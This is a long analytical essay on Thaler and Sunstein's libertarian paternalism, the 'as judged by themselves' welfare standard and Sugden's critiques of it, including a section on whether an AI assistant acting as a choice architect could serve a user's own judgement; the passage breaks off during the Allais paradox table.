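# The "as judged by themselves" standard and whether an AI assistant can meet it

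## What libertarian paternalism promises

Libertarian paternalism is the view that governments, employers and other institutions may steer people toward choices that are good for them, so long as every option stays open. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed it in 2003 and popularised it in their book *Nudge* (2008). Britain and later the United States set up government teams to apply behavioural research to policy. The promise is that steering will leave people better off "as judged by themselves", whatever the person steering them thinks of their lives.

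Thaler improvised the name while answering a question at a conference. He and the economist Shlomo Benartzi had designed Save More Tomorrow, a savings plan in which workers agree in advance to put part of each future pay rise into their pension and can leave whenever they like. Thaler recalls in his Nobel lecture, *From Cashews to Nudges* (2018), that the economist Casey Mulligan agreed the results were impressive but asked whether the plan was paternalism. Thaler stammered that nobody had to join, and that if it was paternalism, it must be a different kind, maybe "libertarian paternalism".

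### The cafeteria

The standard illustration is a school cafeteria. Carolyn, a fictional director of food services for a large city's schools, changes how food is displayed without changing the menu. Some schools put desserts first and others put them last; some put French fries at eye level and others carrot sticks. In the 2008 edition of *Nudge*, these rearrangements raise or lower consumption of many foods by as much as 25 percent, a figure that doesn't come from a real experiment. In the final edition (2021), Thaler and Sunstein drop the figure and write only that consumption changed "noticeably".

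Carolyn then has to decide how to use her power. She could arrange the food to make the pupils best off, arrange it at random, favour the suppliers who pay the largest bribes, or maximise profit. She could also try to respect the pupils' choices by getting them to pick whatever they would have picked on their own. But her experiment has just shown that what they pick depends on the display, and the food has to sit somewhere, so there is no display-free choice for her to copy. Random placement gives the children at some schools a worse diet for no reason.

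Thaler and Sunstein use "choice architect" for anyone who, like Carolyn, decides how to present options to people. A nudge is a change in that presentation that predictably shifts what people choose without removing any option or significantly changing its cost. Moving the fruit to eye level is a nudge, unlike banning junk food.

Libertarian paternalism can include making an option slightly harder to choose. In *Libertarian Paternalism*, Thaler and Sunstein (2003) approve of putting desserts in a separate place, so that diners have to get up again after the meal to fetch one. On a textbook analysis, the extra walk hurts people who want dessert and helps nobody. Thaler and Sunstein argue that some diners would welcome it because they would eat a dessert in front of them but could resist one across the room.

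### Frames and defaults

Position on a counter is one kind of frame, which is any feature of how a choice is presented, such as order, wording or default, as distinct from the options themselves. Wording can have just as strong an effect. *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not an Oxymoron* (Sunstein and Thaler, 2003) gives a medical example. People agree to a risky procedure far more often when told that 90 percent of patients are alive five years later than when told that 10 percent are dead. The two statements carry the same information, and the difference in wording affects doctors as much as everyone else.

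A default is the outcome for a person who does nothing. American workplace pensions traditionally required new employees to fill in a form to join. When one company switched to enrolling everybody who didn't object, the economists Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea found that initial enrolment rose from 49 to 86 percent. A majority also stayed at the default contribution rate of 3 percent of pay, which fewer than 1 percent of the employees hired under the old rule had chosen. Thaler acknowledges that some of those people would have saved more if the company had not enrolled them automatically.

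Sunstein and Thaler argue, in an early draft of the law review article, that an employer cannot stay out of the matter by making everyone tick yes or no, because compulsory choice is also a design. It yields more enrolment than the old form and less than automatic enrolment, and it forces a decision on people who would rather not make one. Thaler (2008) said more generally in *Master Class 2008*, a series of talks, that "It's impossible not to meddle."

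That argument shows that somebody has to pick a display, but not which one they should pick. A choice architect who accepts that influence is unavoidable still needs a standard for deciding which way to push people.

### How the standard got its wording

Thaler and Sunstein did not use the phrase "as judged by themselves" when they first stated the view, in an economics paper of May 2003. There they want "better off" measured "as objectively as possible", which if anything points away from the chooser's own opinion. They add that people sometimes make inferior choices, choices that those people would change if they had all the facts, unlimited reasoning ability and "no lack of willpower". In their law review article that autumn, they replace "willpower" with "self-control" and describe the decisions as inferior in terms of the choosers' own welfare.

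In the same article, Sunstein and Thaler concede that if the arrangement of the food significantly affects what customers select, then customers' true preferences "do not formally exist". They limit this claim to a certain range of options, since nobody wants to save 99 percent of their income, however the form is designed. Within that range, they argue that steering is unavoidable because people have no settled preference. Five years later, they proposed letting people's own judgement decide whether the steering had succeeded. The two positions are compatible only if a person can lack a preference about the cake and still judge whether they are better off.

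The standard's well-known wording dates from 2008, when Thaler and Sunstein called a policy paternalistic if it tries to influence choices so as to "make choosers better off, as judged by themselves", with the last four words in italics. In the next sentence, they return to the idealised chooser, who now has full attention as well as the other attributes. A few pages later, they contrast people's own preferences with "those of some bureaucrat".

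Thaler lost patience with critics who kept reading the book as a licence for experts to tell people how to live. In his memoir *Misbehaving* (2015), he wonders whether the italicised phrase "as judged by themselves" should also have been in bold and a large font. "We just want to reduce what people would themselves call errors," he writes, in a passage that the economist Robert Sugden quotes in *Do people really want to be nudged towards healthy lifestyles?* (2016).

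In 2008, *Nudge* used a list of ideal conditions to explain what was wrong with people's decisions. In the final edition, published in 2021, Thaler and Sunstein state that their goal is to help people choose as they would have chosen under those conditions, with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. They also describe their view as a paternalism of means and not of ends.

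The favourite illustration of that distinction is satellite navigation. The driver enters a destination, and the device proposes a route, which the driver can ignore. Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, a reply to Sugden, still calls this paternalistic, because the device is supposed to find a better route than the driver would. On his account, the "as judged by themselves" clause is meant to hold paternalists to the goals of the people they influence, not to rebut the charge of paternalism. He adds that welfare is what ultimately matters, and that people's own judgements are a good but imperfect test of it. The chooser's verdict is therefore strong evidence of whether a nudge worked, but perhaps not conclusive.

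In the best cases, the standard is quite concrete. Benartzi and Thaler asked employees to bring in their latest pension statements, then showed them the likely spread of retirement income from three unnamed portfolios. One was the employee's own, and the other two copied the average and median choices of their colleagues. Only 20 percent preferred their own portfolio to the median one. The employees did the judging, and most judged against their own earlier decision. Choices about dinner are harder to judge this way, because these employees were comparing amounts of the same thing, retirement income, from unlabeled options.

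### Three judgements about one pizza

An assistant, in this report, is a conversational AI system that answers, advises or acts for its user. Suppose a user mentions to an assistant on Monday that she is on a diet, then asks it at 11:30 on Thursday night to order her a pizza. Which response would leave her better off, as judged by herself?

Her judgement right now favours the pizza. She hasn't forgotten the diet, and she is an adult asking for food.

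The user may well judge differently in a calm moment. Thaler observes that people plan to start diets next month, not tonight at dinner, and much of his work on saving uses the same gap. Save More Tomorrow asks workers about saving from a future pay rise because they find it easy to plan restraint for later. He once took a bowl of cashews away from dinner guests who were spoiling their appetites, and they thanked him. The user might likewise thank an assistant on Friday morning for talking her out of the pizza. But she might also wake up thinking that a pizza was exactly right after a fourteen-hour shift, in which case her judgement on Friday would differ from her calm judgement on Monday. Sunstein raises this problem when he asks whether the judgement before or after the nudge should count, since the nudge may have changed the person's mind.

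The third candidate is the judgement of an idealised version of her, with all the relevant facts, unlimited powers of reasoning and perfect self-control. This version might agree with her judgement on Monday, or it might conclude that the diet is a bad one and that she should eat. Because this version doesn't exist, somebody has to work out what it would think. Economists call the result a latent preference, and whether real people have such preferences is disputed.

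These differences matter in practice because some of the three judgements are harder to find out than others. The assistant can read the first from the request, and it can ask about the second or remember it from Monday. For the third it needs a theory of what counts as an error, which has to come from somewhere other than the user. In his Nobel lecture, Thaler combines the last two when he describes the right choice as the one people would make if they were fully informed and in a "cold state", free of arousal and temptation. He concedes that it can be difficult to decide which choices qualify, but thinks the concept should be clear in principle. That seems about right for the pension form, but a user ordering pizza might choose one dinner in a cold state and a different one if fully informed.

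The assistant must respect the libertarian half of the view whichever judgement it serves. If she says she wants the pizza, ordering it must remain easy.

### The assistant as a choice architect

Thaler and Sunstein wrote with cafeterias, forms and pension plans in mind, but their definition of a choice architect was always broader. In *Nudge*, it includes a doctor who describes the alternative treatments to a patient and a parent who talks a child through the options for school, both of whom influence choices by talking. Sunstein (2013), in *The Storrs Lectures*, extends the list to the tablet people switch on and the websites they visit, and he later repeats the point in *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics*: "No website lacks a design."

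An AI assistant easily fits the definition. Suppose a user asks what she can still get delivered. Dozens of kitchens may be open, so an assistant that names three leaves out the rest. It also decides which to list first and how to describe each one, and she may respond differently to "a light noodle soup" than to "the soup place". If the assistant also places orders, it sets defaults, such as the size of the pizza when she doesn't specify one. Mentioning the diet frames her choice. Saying nothing about it is also a decision, as is asking whether she is sure, just as an employer who makes employees tick a box has still decided how they will choose.

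The satellite navigation comparison fits less well here. The device can confine itself to means because the driver has entered one destination, but the dieter has given the assistant two goals on different days, and any helpful reply has to favor one of them.

An assistant might have information about the individual that Carolyn lacks. Human choice architects mostly design for groups. Thaler and Sunstein would set a workplace default by asking what reflective employees in that position would want, and the answers are sensible guesses about the typical case: most people would want last year's health insurance to continue, but contributions to a childcare account should probably reset to zero each year, because any unspent money is forfeited. For cases where a planner cannot measure welfare directly, they suggest three substitutes in their 2003 paper: copy what the majority would choose if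 asked, require everyone to choose explicitly, or pick the arrangement from which the fewest people opt out. They admit that the first becomes circular if the majority's choice depends on the default.

The third has a similar weakness, as Thaler's own later evidence shows. When Sweden launched a national pension scheme in 2000, the government advertised heavily, urging citizens to build their own portfolios instead of taking the default fund, and two thirds of them did. The advertising then stopped, and in recent years nearly 99 percent of new entrants have ended up in the default. Thaler reports that 97 percent of the original do-it-yourself investors still had self-managed portfolios some 17 years later, mostly through inaction. The groups are not identical, since the later entrants were younger and more often immigrants. Even so, almost no one in either group left the option they had been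 nudged toward, and a planner who counted opt-outs would have concluded that both groups were content.

An AI assistant does not have to rely on what is typical or on how many people opt out. It has heard this user mention the diet, may know about the fourteen-hour shift, and can ask her a question and take account of the answer. This may still not be enough to know her judgement. Critics of libertarian paternalism have argued that people often have no settled judgement to serve, that behaviour would not reveal such a judgement even if it existed, and that no planner could gather enough personal knowledge to act on it. They were writing about human planners, and it remains an open question whether an assistant that infers preferences from conversation can know what its user would endorse any better than a human choice architect can.

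## The defence of the standard and the dispute over its meaning

Whether people have a judgement to serve, and who could find it out, depends on which judgement Thaler and Sunstein meant. Sugden argued in 2016 that *Nudge* gives two different answers and switches between them to suit its argument. Sunstein responded in 2017 by sorting nudges into three categories, and Sugden replied a few months later. They turned out to agree about many cases, but they still disputed how many people regard their own habits as failures of self-control, and what a choice architect should do when people will approve of whichever option they get.

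### Means and ends

Sunstein accepts the label of paternalist, so his defence rests on the claim that he is paternalistic only about means. A navigation device would be paternalistic about ends if it took a driver to the gym when she had asked for the casino. In *Nudges, Agency, Navigability, and Abstraction*, Sunstein (2016) says that a good choice architect provides "navigability", meaning an easier path to wherever people already want to go.

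Sunstein is most persuasive when he uses examples, which he thinks his critics avoid. On his reading, the economists Glen Whitman and Mario Rizzo doubt that anyone can establish a standard for saying which choices make a person better off. He answers with seven short stories about a man called Jones. In one, Jones buys the more expensive of two identical radios. In another, he orders fish tacos out of habit, forgetting that he no longer likes them. He also picks a health plan that is worse than another in several ways and better in none. And he thinks joining his employer's pension plan would be an excellent idea, but for five years he keeps putting it off until the next month. One would need an odd theory of welfare to deny that Jones has made mistakes by his own standards, and nobody has to supply him with new values to say so.

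The first of Sunstein's three categories covers people who have a clear preference before the nudge arrives. Luke has heart disease and wants to take his medication, but he forgets, so his doctor sends him text messages. Meredith would like to lose some weight without giving up the foods she enjoys, and calorie labels on menus lead her to order a lighter dish now and then. Edna is a professor who has always meant to join her university's pension plan and is a little embarrassed that she hasn't. When the university starts enrolling everyone who doesn't object, she is delighted. Sugden accepts that the standard works in such cases.

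He does object to calling them paternalism. If a navigation device is paternalistic, he says, then so are the road atlas, the car mechanic and the chef, and the word has lost any useful meaning. He prefers a definition by the policy scholars Julian Le Grand and Bill New, under which a government is paternalistic when it intends to correct a person's failure of judgement for that person's own good. Luke's text messages hardly qualify, because nothing is wrong with Luke's judgement. Sunstein himself similarly writes in a recent essay that respecting someone's wish not to choose isn't paternalistic. A driver who turns on the navigation has arguably expressed that wish about the route.

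This dispute is partly about a word, but it affects how much the easy cases can prove. Hardly anyone would have complained about Luke's reminders, so they are a weak test of whether the standard restrains paternalists. The stories also stipulate the characters' ends. Sunstein tells his readers that Meredith wants to lose weight, but a restaurant that prints calorie counts doesn't know whether any particular diner does. He acknowledges that the line between means and ends is sometimes blurred, but maintains that most cases are easy.

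### Two readings of the clause

On one reading of "as judged by themselves", the judge is the idealised chooser, who makes no errors. On the other, the judge is the actual person, who makes the judgement in a calm moment and still acknowledges it when failing to act on it. Sugden argues that Thaler and Sunstein need the first reading to cover the range of policies they recommend, and the second to make it sound as though people want those policies.

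The dinner guests who thanked Thaler for removing the cashews fit the second reading well. Tom, a dieter in *Nudge*, might fit it too. He accepts an invitation to a business dinner, expecting to stop at one glass of wine and skip dessert, but the host orders another bottle and the waiter brings the dessert cart. Sugden can easily imagine Tom choosing a crème brûlée while admitting that he is acting against his better judgement. If Tom also had some doubts about his willpower when he accepted, it is reasonable to say that he wanted help keeping his resolution.

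Sugden contrasts him with a man he calls Bill, who fits Thaler and Sunstein's remark that someone can eat a high-fat diet for years without any warning signs until the heart attack. Bill believes that he is eating sensibly. He may well be wrong, and a doctor could explain why. But Thaler promised to reduce only what people would themselves call errors, and Bill doesn't call his diet an error until he has the heart attack. Anyone who says that Bill wanted a nudge has to appeal to what a hypothetical, better-informed Bill would want.

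Sugden argues that the same thing happens in the book's discussion of obesity. Thaler and Sunstein list the medical risks and conclude that people's current diets can't reasonably be considered the best way to promote their well-being. They infer from the fact that a person is overweight that the person's reasoning must contain a mistake, without identifying one. They add that many smokers, drinkers and overeaters pay others to help them make better decisions, but Sugden takes this to describe only a small minority of obese people. He says that advocates of nudging the rest should admit that it is paternalistic and defend it as such, though he does not say that it would be wrong.

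Sunstein's admission that he is a paternalist answers part of this charge, but it doesn't explain whose judgement counts in Bill's case. Sunstein sees no difficulty in helping people who lack information, and for some nudges he seems to be right. If Bill learns from a warning label what the fat is doing to his arteries and changes his diet, the real Bill has made the judgement. If the cafeteria moves the butter out of his sight instead, he may eat less of it without changing his opinion, and only the imaginary Bill has approved. The two readings therefore differ most for nudges that change what people do without telling them anything.

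Other critics have made the same point without deciding whether people like Bill are irrational. Scoccia (2019), in *Paternalisms and Nudges*, discusses the libertarian complaint that smoking and overeating are often rational, so nudges against them impose ends that smokers and overeaters reject. Scoccia thinks it is difficult to say whether the behaviour is rational, but he agrees with the libertarians that Thaler and Sunstein don't take people's true preferences seriously enough. That seems a stronger position than the libertarian one, because people who claim to serve smokers' preferences should take an interest in what those preferences are, whether or not smoking is rational.

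### Why Jane chooses the cake

Sunstein's second category covers people who know they have a self-control problem. Ted smokes, wishes he had never started and has been unable to quit. His government puts graphic pictures of diseased smokers on cigarette packets. He can't bear to look at them, and he quits. Joan is a student who drinks more than she would like. Her university tells its students, accurately, that four out of five of them drink twice a month or less, and she cuts back. Both wanted to change beforehand and are glad afterwards. Sugden agrees that the standard makes sense for Ted and Joan, but he questions how many people are like them.

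Sugden had explained this doubt in 2016 with a thought experiment. Jane is healthy but seriously overweight, and she usually takes the cream cake in the cafeteria even though she knows dieticians recommend the fruit. He imagines a questionnaire that asks her why and offers eight possible answers.

| Jane's reason for choosing the cake | What may lie behind it, according to Sugden |
|---|---|
| She always resolves not to have cake, but can't resist when she sees it | Failure of self-control |
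| She loves sweet and fatty food, and living to a great age doesn't appeal to her | Difficulty imagining what makes old people happy |
| She will eat better when she is a few years older | Procrastination, or a wrong guess about her future tastes |
| The advice is unrealistic, and most people she knows eat as much fat and sugar as she does | Copying others, or choosing a flattering comparison |
| Her grandparents were thin and died fairly young | Giving family experience more weight than statistics |
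| Her grandparents were fat and lived to a ripe old age | Giving family experience more weight than statistics |
| Experts keep changing their advice | Doubting advice because it is unwelcome |
| She puts on weight whatever she eats | Self-deception about how much she eats |

Psychologists would recognise a familiar bias or habit of thought in every row, but the first is the only one in which Jane says she failed to do what she intended. In the other seven, she says she knows what she is doing and that the experts have overlooked something about her. Sugden guesses that most people would rather not explain their own behaviour as a mistake, and that these seven answers would be more common than the first.

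Sugden then rewrites the first answer to remove the confession. Jane now says that she has resolved not to eat cake very often, but has it when she is in the mood because she doesn't believe in being obsessive about resolutions. This might be an excuse, or it might be true, since people can reasonably value spontaneity. If Jane gives this answer calmly, with no cake in sight, Sugden thinks that nobody is entitled to say that she eats cake against her own judgement. The dieter mentioned earlier, who orders a late pizza, could say much the same to an assistant, which would have to decide whether to believe her.

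Nobody has filled in the questionnaire, however, so the ratio of one confession to seven excuses reflects only how many of each Sugden chose to write. The answers are also less distinct than they look in the table. A Jane who plans to eat better in a few years already agrees with the dieticians about how she should eventually eat. She resembles Edna, who kept meaning to join the pension plan, and Sugden accepts that the standard works for Edna. A Jane who thinks she gains weight whatever she eats is making a factual claim, and a food diary might change her mind. So a real person who doesn't confess to weakness of will could also come to endorse a nudge toward the fruit. Sugden's argument still holds against anyone who doesn't find out which answer Jane would give.

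### Surveys and lockouts

Sunstein tested Sugden's guess with a survey. He asked roughly 200 people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, whether they had any issue of self-control. He introduced the question by saying that many people believe they do, "whether large or small", and mentioned eating, smoking, drinking and failing to save. Seventy percent agreed that they had such an issue (55 percent somewhat and 15 percent strongly), and 22 percent disagreed.

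Sugden replied that this makes it very easy to say yes, since a respondent can search her whole life for one small lapse. He added that the opening words are themselves a nudge, much like the message about other students' drinking that worked on Joan. Both criticisms seem right. Besides, Sugden's guess was about how people explain a particular choice that they keep making, and Sunstein didn't ask about any particular choice. Someone who says yes because she spends too much on shoes hasn't said that she wants anyone to move the cake. The survey does make it hard to believe that most people think of themselves as fully in control, but Sugden hadn't claimed that they do.

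He suggested looking instead at how many people use devices that are openly meant to restrain them, such as a "panic button" that lets online gamblers lock themselves out of their accounts. His figures come from a news report, The Independent's *William Hill* (2016). The bookmaker William Hill had 2.7 million online users, who were locking about 3,000 accounts a week, or roughly one in 900, for periods from 24 hours to six weeks.

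Sugden does not say whether he considers the number large or small, and it is difficult to tell. If the weekly rate held for a year and nobody used the button twice, nearly 6 percent of users would have locked themselves out, but people who choose a 24-hour break probably do use it again. Many of the 2.7 million may bet only occasionally and have nothing to restrain, and a gambler who badly needs the button may be the least likely to press it. The count also depends on when it was taken, because weekly lockouts had risen by half since the start of that year, only a couple of months after the button became available.

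More recent figures suggest that a substantial number of people will accept much tougher limits. Gamstop (2026), which lets people in the UK exclude themselves from online gambling, reports that 614,738 people are currently excluded. More than half of them chose the maximum term of five years. This is better evidence than survey answers because these people gave something up. But it comes from gambling, where the losses are easy to see, and there is no comparable register for people who want to avoid foods such as cream cake. It also measures demand for restraints that people choose for themselves, which doesn't show that they want someone else to decide which of their other habits need work.

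### Whether people want nudges for themselves

Sugden asked in the title of his 2016 paper whether people really want nudges toward healthy lifestyles, and Sunstein answered that they do. Strong majorities approve of such nudges in the United States, Britain, Germany, France, Italy and Australia. Sunstein discusses a survey of 952 people in which William Hagman and colleagues described a company that puts healthy food at eye level in its cafeteria and sweets behind the counter. About 83 percent of the Swedes and 76 percent of the Americans found this acceptable.

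Sugden doesn't dispute that majorities approve of nudges, but he objects that a person can approve of a policy because it will be good for other people, and tolerate its effects on herself as a minor drawback. Sunstein had anticipated a similar objection, and cited *American attitudes toward nudges* (Jung and Mellers, 2016) as evidence that people want nudges for themselves too. In the relevant experiment, Jung and Mellers described nudges to 800 Americans, telling some how the policy would affect "you" and others how it would affect "people". Overall support was the same in both groups.

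This is fairly weak support for Sunstein's conclusion. The five topics were medical coverage, retirement saving, credit cards, organ donation and hotel towels, so nobody was considering their own diet, smoking or drinking. In a separate sample of 250 people, 58 percent supported putting salads and lower-calorie foods first in school cafeterias and 25 percent opposed it, but the diners would be schoolchildren. Sugden also notes that other experimenters have found more support for policies when the rationale refers to "people" than when it refers to "you". Participants in those experiments seem to have expected the policies to work better on others than on themselves. However, most of the policies were taxes and other incentives, so the experiments provide only limited evidence about nudges.

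The economists Ayala Arad and Ariel Rubinstein addressed the question more directly by asking people to choose between methods of influence. *The People's Perspective on Libertarian-Paternalistic Policies* (2018) reports their three online experiments with students in Germany, Israel and the United States. In nearly every case, most students viewed the nudge positively, but between 28 and 53 percent viewed it negatively, depending on the country and the nudge. One proposal was to play background music in workplace cafeterias to lead people to choose healthier food. Between 55 and 67 percent preferred that the government label the healthy food instead, even if the music would work better.

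Those students shared the goal, or at least the experimenters held it constant, but they were still willing to give up some progress toward it to avoid the music. This is a problem for a defence based on means and ends. Drivers rarely mind how a navigation device calculates their route, but people do mind how others influence what they eat, so they judge the method as well as the result.

In another experiment, Arad and Rubinstein asked some students whether they would join a plan that saved 8 percent of their salary by default. They told others that the government had required employers to enrol everyone in such a plan, and asked whether they would opt out. More students said they would join the first plan than said they would stay in the second. Both plans had the same savings rate and allowed students to leave, so some students apparently rejected an arrangement they would have chosen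 had the government not been promoting it. The participants were students answering hypothetical questions, so the exact percentages may not apply to real employees. But a choice architect who knew that someone wanted to save 8 percent would still not know whether she wanted to be enrolled automatically.

### Mary's health plan and Thomas's operation

Sunstein's third category contains the cases he finds hardest. Mary's employer enrols her in a Bronze health plan, which is cheap but covers less. She likes it and doesn't want to switch. If she had started out in the expensive Gold plan, she would have liked that and not wanted to switch either. Thomas is seriously ill and unsure whether to have an operation. His doctor recommends it and stresses what he could lose by refusing, so he agrees. If the doctor had advised against it and stressed what he could lose by going ahead, he would have agreed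 not to have it.

Neither Mary nor Thomas has a preference that the nudge could serve, and both will be content whatever happens. Sunstein says that in choosing between the two worlds "there is no escaping at least some kind of welfarist analysis". Someone has to ask directly what would make their lives go better, or find out what informed people typically choose when they have to choose actively. He maintains that the standard is still useful because it rules out some nudges. Another of his characters, Gretchen, happily eats high-calorie meals until her employer makes the salads more prominent, and then happily eats salad. If she had disliked the salad, the nudge would have failed the standard.

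That gives the person affected a valuable veto, but a weak one if the choice architect can also influence whether she uses it. Sunstein recognises this danger and recalls the end of *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, where Winston Smith comes to love Big Brother. A patient who asks an assistant about an operation is in a position like Thomas's, since the assistant must put either the benefits or the risks first, and she may later thank it partly because of the order it chose.

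Sugden thinks that even the veto assumes too much. On his account, the doctor has put Thomas in a context that brings out one of his possible judgements, rather than replacing his old preference with a new one. If, shortly before the operation, Thomas looks at a medical website that emphasises the risks, he may wish that he had refused. Sunstein needs a reason to ignore this later judgement before he can count Thomas's approval in the consulting room as the verdict.

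Sugden offers no data on how often patients actually change their minds like this. Some preferences probably settle. Gretchen may get used to salad and go on liking it wherever the employer puts the cake. But stable preferences wouldn't make the standard a useful guide, because she might have settled just as comfortably into the old menu, and would approve of whichever nudge came first. If her preferences don't settle, whether she approves depends on when someone asks her.

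The welfare inquiry that Sunstein proposes would break the tie, but he says little about how to conduct it. An expert could compare Mary's likely medical bills under each plan, but would still have to decide how much Mary should pay for peace of mind, and Mary has no fixed view on that. Sugden warns that making welfare the ultimate aim, as Sunstein does, could allow a well-advised choice architect to overrule the chooser whenever the architect seemed the better judge of the chooser's welfare. He recommends treating people's own judgements as the rule that choice architects must follow, and welfare as the reason for having the rule.

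Under that rule, the choice architect needs a way to decide between the judgements Thomas makes in different contexts. Sugden says this is why Thaler and Sunstein need latent preferences, which would stay the same whether Thomas was listening to his doctor or reading the website. He doesn't believe psychology gives any reason to think people have such preferences.

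## The objection that there is no inner rational agent

Sugden set out this doubt in full with two other economists, Gerardo Infante and Guilhem Lecouteux. Their 2016 paper, *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, criticises preference purification, the attempt to reconstruct people's latent preferences by removing the effects of error from their actual choices. It argues that there is no general reason to expect people to have latent preferences where libertarian paternalists need them. This objection is more basic than the usual one, that latent preferences are hard to discover.

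### What the standard has to assume

Their argument begins with the example of Carolyn's cafeteria. Carolyn can't simply follow the pupils' choices, because those change with how the food is displayed, so Thaler and Sunstein appeal instead to the judgement of an idealised chooser.

The standard works only if that judgement stays the same however the food is displayed. If a pupil's latent preference were for fruit whenever the fruit was in front, and for cake whenever the cake was, any display would meet Carolyn's standard, so it wouldn't help her choose one. Infante and colleagues point out that Thaler and Sunstein never defend this assumption, and instead portray their opponents as believing that ordinary people have superhuman powers of reasoning. Readers know that people lack such powers, and may conclude that this must be why their choices vary with the display. Infante and colleagues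 reject that inference.

Latent preferences also have to be subjective, expressing the person's own view of what matters. A planner with an objective measure of well-being could apply it without asking what the person would have chosen under ideal conditions. But subjective preferences can't get their consistency from an external scale, as a ranking by price does. No such scale determines how much health a slice of cake is worth to a particular pupil. If the pupil's latent preferences are consistent, the pupil must have some way of reasoning that makes them so.

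The standard therefore assumes that everyone could reason their way to a consistent ranking that doesn't depend on context, if ordinary psychology didn't interfere. Infante and colleagues call this capacity the inner rational agent, and picture it trapped inside a psychological shell that distorts its information and its decisions. They don't accuse any economist of literally believing this. In a follow-up, *‘On the Econ within’*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) explain that the inner agent is just the assumed capacity. But they find the assumption odd in behavioural economists, who set out to replace the perfectly rational "Econ" of the textbooks with a real human being and ended up modelling a faulty Econ.

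The last premise is that psychology does not support the assumption. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman argued in 1996 that rational behaviour needs a psychological explanation as much as irrational behaviour does. We can explain why cake sells better at the front of the counter by describing how the display directs attention and how attention affects the weight people give to taste and health. Calling one distribution of attention the correct one adds nothing to that explanation.

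Infante and colleagues doubt that the inner rational agent could be Kahneman's System 2, which is slow and reflective, in contrast to the fast, automatic System 1. They argue that System 2 evolved later and seems mostly to help when System 1 runs into trouble, so it may not be able to produce a full set of preferences on its own. I wouldn't put much weight on the evolutionary point, since a system that evolved later can still work well. But anyone who relies on System 2 to rank cake and fruit consistently needs some evidence that it can.

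### Mugs and Mars bars

Thaler himself helped produce one of the findings behind this objection. In 1990, he, Kahneman and the economist Jack Knetsch randomly assigned students to different versions of a task. In one version, students said whether they would rather have a coffee mug or money, for each of a range of amounts. In another, students were given a mug and said whether they would sell it back for each of the same amounts. Either way, each student would go home with a mug or with money. The median valuation was $3.12 among the choosers and $7.12 among the sellers, probably because losing a mug feels worse than failing to gain one.

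Owning the mug doesn't look like a good reason to value it more than twice as highly. But the result can't show whether the sellers' $7.12 is too high or the choosers' $3.12 is too low. It also doesn't show that any one student was inconsistent, because the choosers and the sellers were different people. Still, they were assigned at random, so it's reasonable to think that many would have given a different answer in the other group.

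In a 1998 experiment by Read and van Leeuwen, workers chose a free snack, such as an apple or a Mars bar, to be delivered at a set time a week later. Some chose after lunch and others in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier, and the researchers varied the delivery time separately. For a given delivery time, workers were more likely to pick something unhealthy if they chose in the late afternoon. The time of day when someone chooses a snack is a poor reason for them to eat a different one a week later. But again, the inconsistency doesn't show whether the apple or the Mars bar was the mistake.

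The people who had just eaten were also choosing in a particular context, even though they were closer to Thaler's "cold state". Someone who isn't hungry may underestimate how much she will want the chocolate next week, just as someone who is hungry may overestimate it. The same applies to the dieter who makes her plans on Monday and orders a pizza on Thursday night. Her plan may well be the better guide, but the fact that she made it calmly isn't enough to show that.

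Asking which choice would make people happier doesn't avoid the problem, because judgements about happiness also vary with attention. Kahneman and David Schkade found that people judging their satisfaction with life can give too much weight to whatever aspect of it they are thinking about.

### Mistakes that nobody disputes

Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are plainly mistakes. Energy companies sell the same product under different tariffs, and when the tariffs are complicated, customers often fail to pick the cheapest. These customers would presumably rather pay less for the same electricity. Sunstein's Jones, who buys the more expensive of two identical radios, makes the same kind of mistake.

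False beliefs are another easy case. Hausman (2022), in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, uses the example of Gertrude in *Hamlet*, who drinks wine without knowing it is poisoned. Once her belief is corrected, her existing preferences are enough to show that drinking it was a mistake.

The standard is still useful despite these concessions. An assistant that finds its user a cheaper tariff for the same electricity, or tells her that a dish contains something she is allergic to, can reasonably say that she is better off by her own judgement. In both cases it can appeal to an independent fact, the price or the ingredient, but no such fact settles whether she should value a mug at $3 or $7.

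### Joe and SuperReasoner

Infante and colleagues test the idea of latent preference with a thought experiment. Joe is an ordinary man in a cafeteria who chooses whichever of cream cake and fruit is displayed more prominently, and would even pay a little extra for it. SuperReasoner has Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory, Gandhi's self-control and every piece of published information. He is otherwise just like Joe, including in his tastes and feelings. By Thaler and Sunstein's definition, Joe latently prefers whatever SuperReasoner would choose. Infante and colleagues ask whether SuperReasoner would choose the same food wherever it was on the counter.

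One reason to think he might not comes from the economist Michael Bacharach, who argued that decision theory has no neutral way of saying when two options are the same. If Joe sees "the cake at the front" and "the cake at the back" as different things, he can consistently want one and not the other. This seems a bit unconvincing, because most people would agree, if asked, that the cake's position makes no difference to its value. Infante and colleagues' argument doesn't depend on denying that.

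Suppose instead that position is irrelevant. The philosopher Daniel Hausman, who named preference purification in a 2012 book, defines a preference as a comparison that takes into account everything the person considers relevant. On that definition, SuperReasoner can't prefer the cake just because it is in front. He knows exactly what the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. But he still needs to know how much enjoyment is worth giving up for a given gain in health, and if Joe's values don't determine that, neither information nor computing power will.

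In that case, SuperReasoner's preferences are incomplete. He doesn't prefer either the cake or the fruit, and he isn't indifferent between them. Thoma (2026), in *The precision fallacy*, illustrates the difference with someone choosing between a small flat near nature and a larger one with a shorter commute. If she were exactly indifferent, making the second flat slightly bigger should lead her to prefer it, but often it doesn't. There may be a range of sizes over which nothing in her attitudes determines which flat she should prefer.

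SuperReasoner still has to eat something, and he still feels Joe's inclination to take whatever is in front. Infante and colleagues think he would break no principle of sound reasoning by following it. His choice would then depend on the display even though he had made no mistake, so Joe's choice depending on the display doesn't show that Joe has made one.

A defender could insist that a rational person must have complete preferences. SuperReasoner would then have to settle on a ranking, arbitrarily if necessary. But Carolyn could not know which ranking he would choose, and it would be hard to call that ranking Joe's.

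The statistician Leonard Savage once did something like this to himself. He had laid down axioms for expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under risk. The economist Maurice Allais gave him two problems:

| Problem | Safer gamble | Riskier gamble | Savage's first choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $500,000 for certain | 10% chance of $2.5 million, 89% chance of $500,000, 1% chance of nothing | Safer |
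| 2 | 11% chance of $500,000, otherwise nothing | 10% chance of $2.5 million, otherwise nothing | Riskier |

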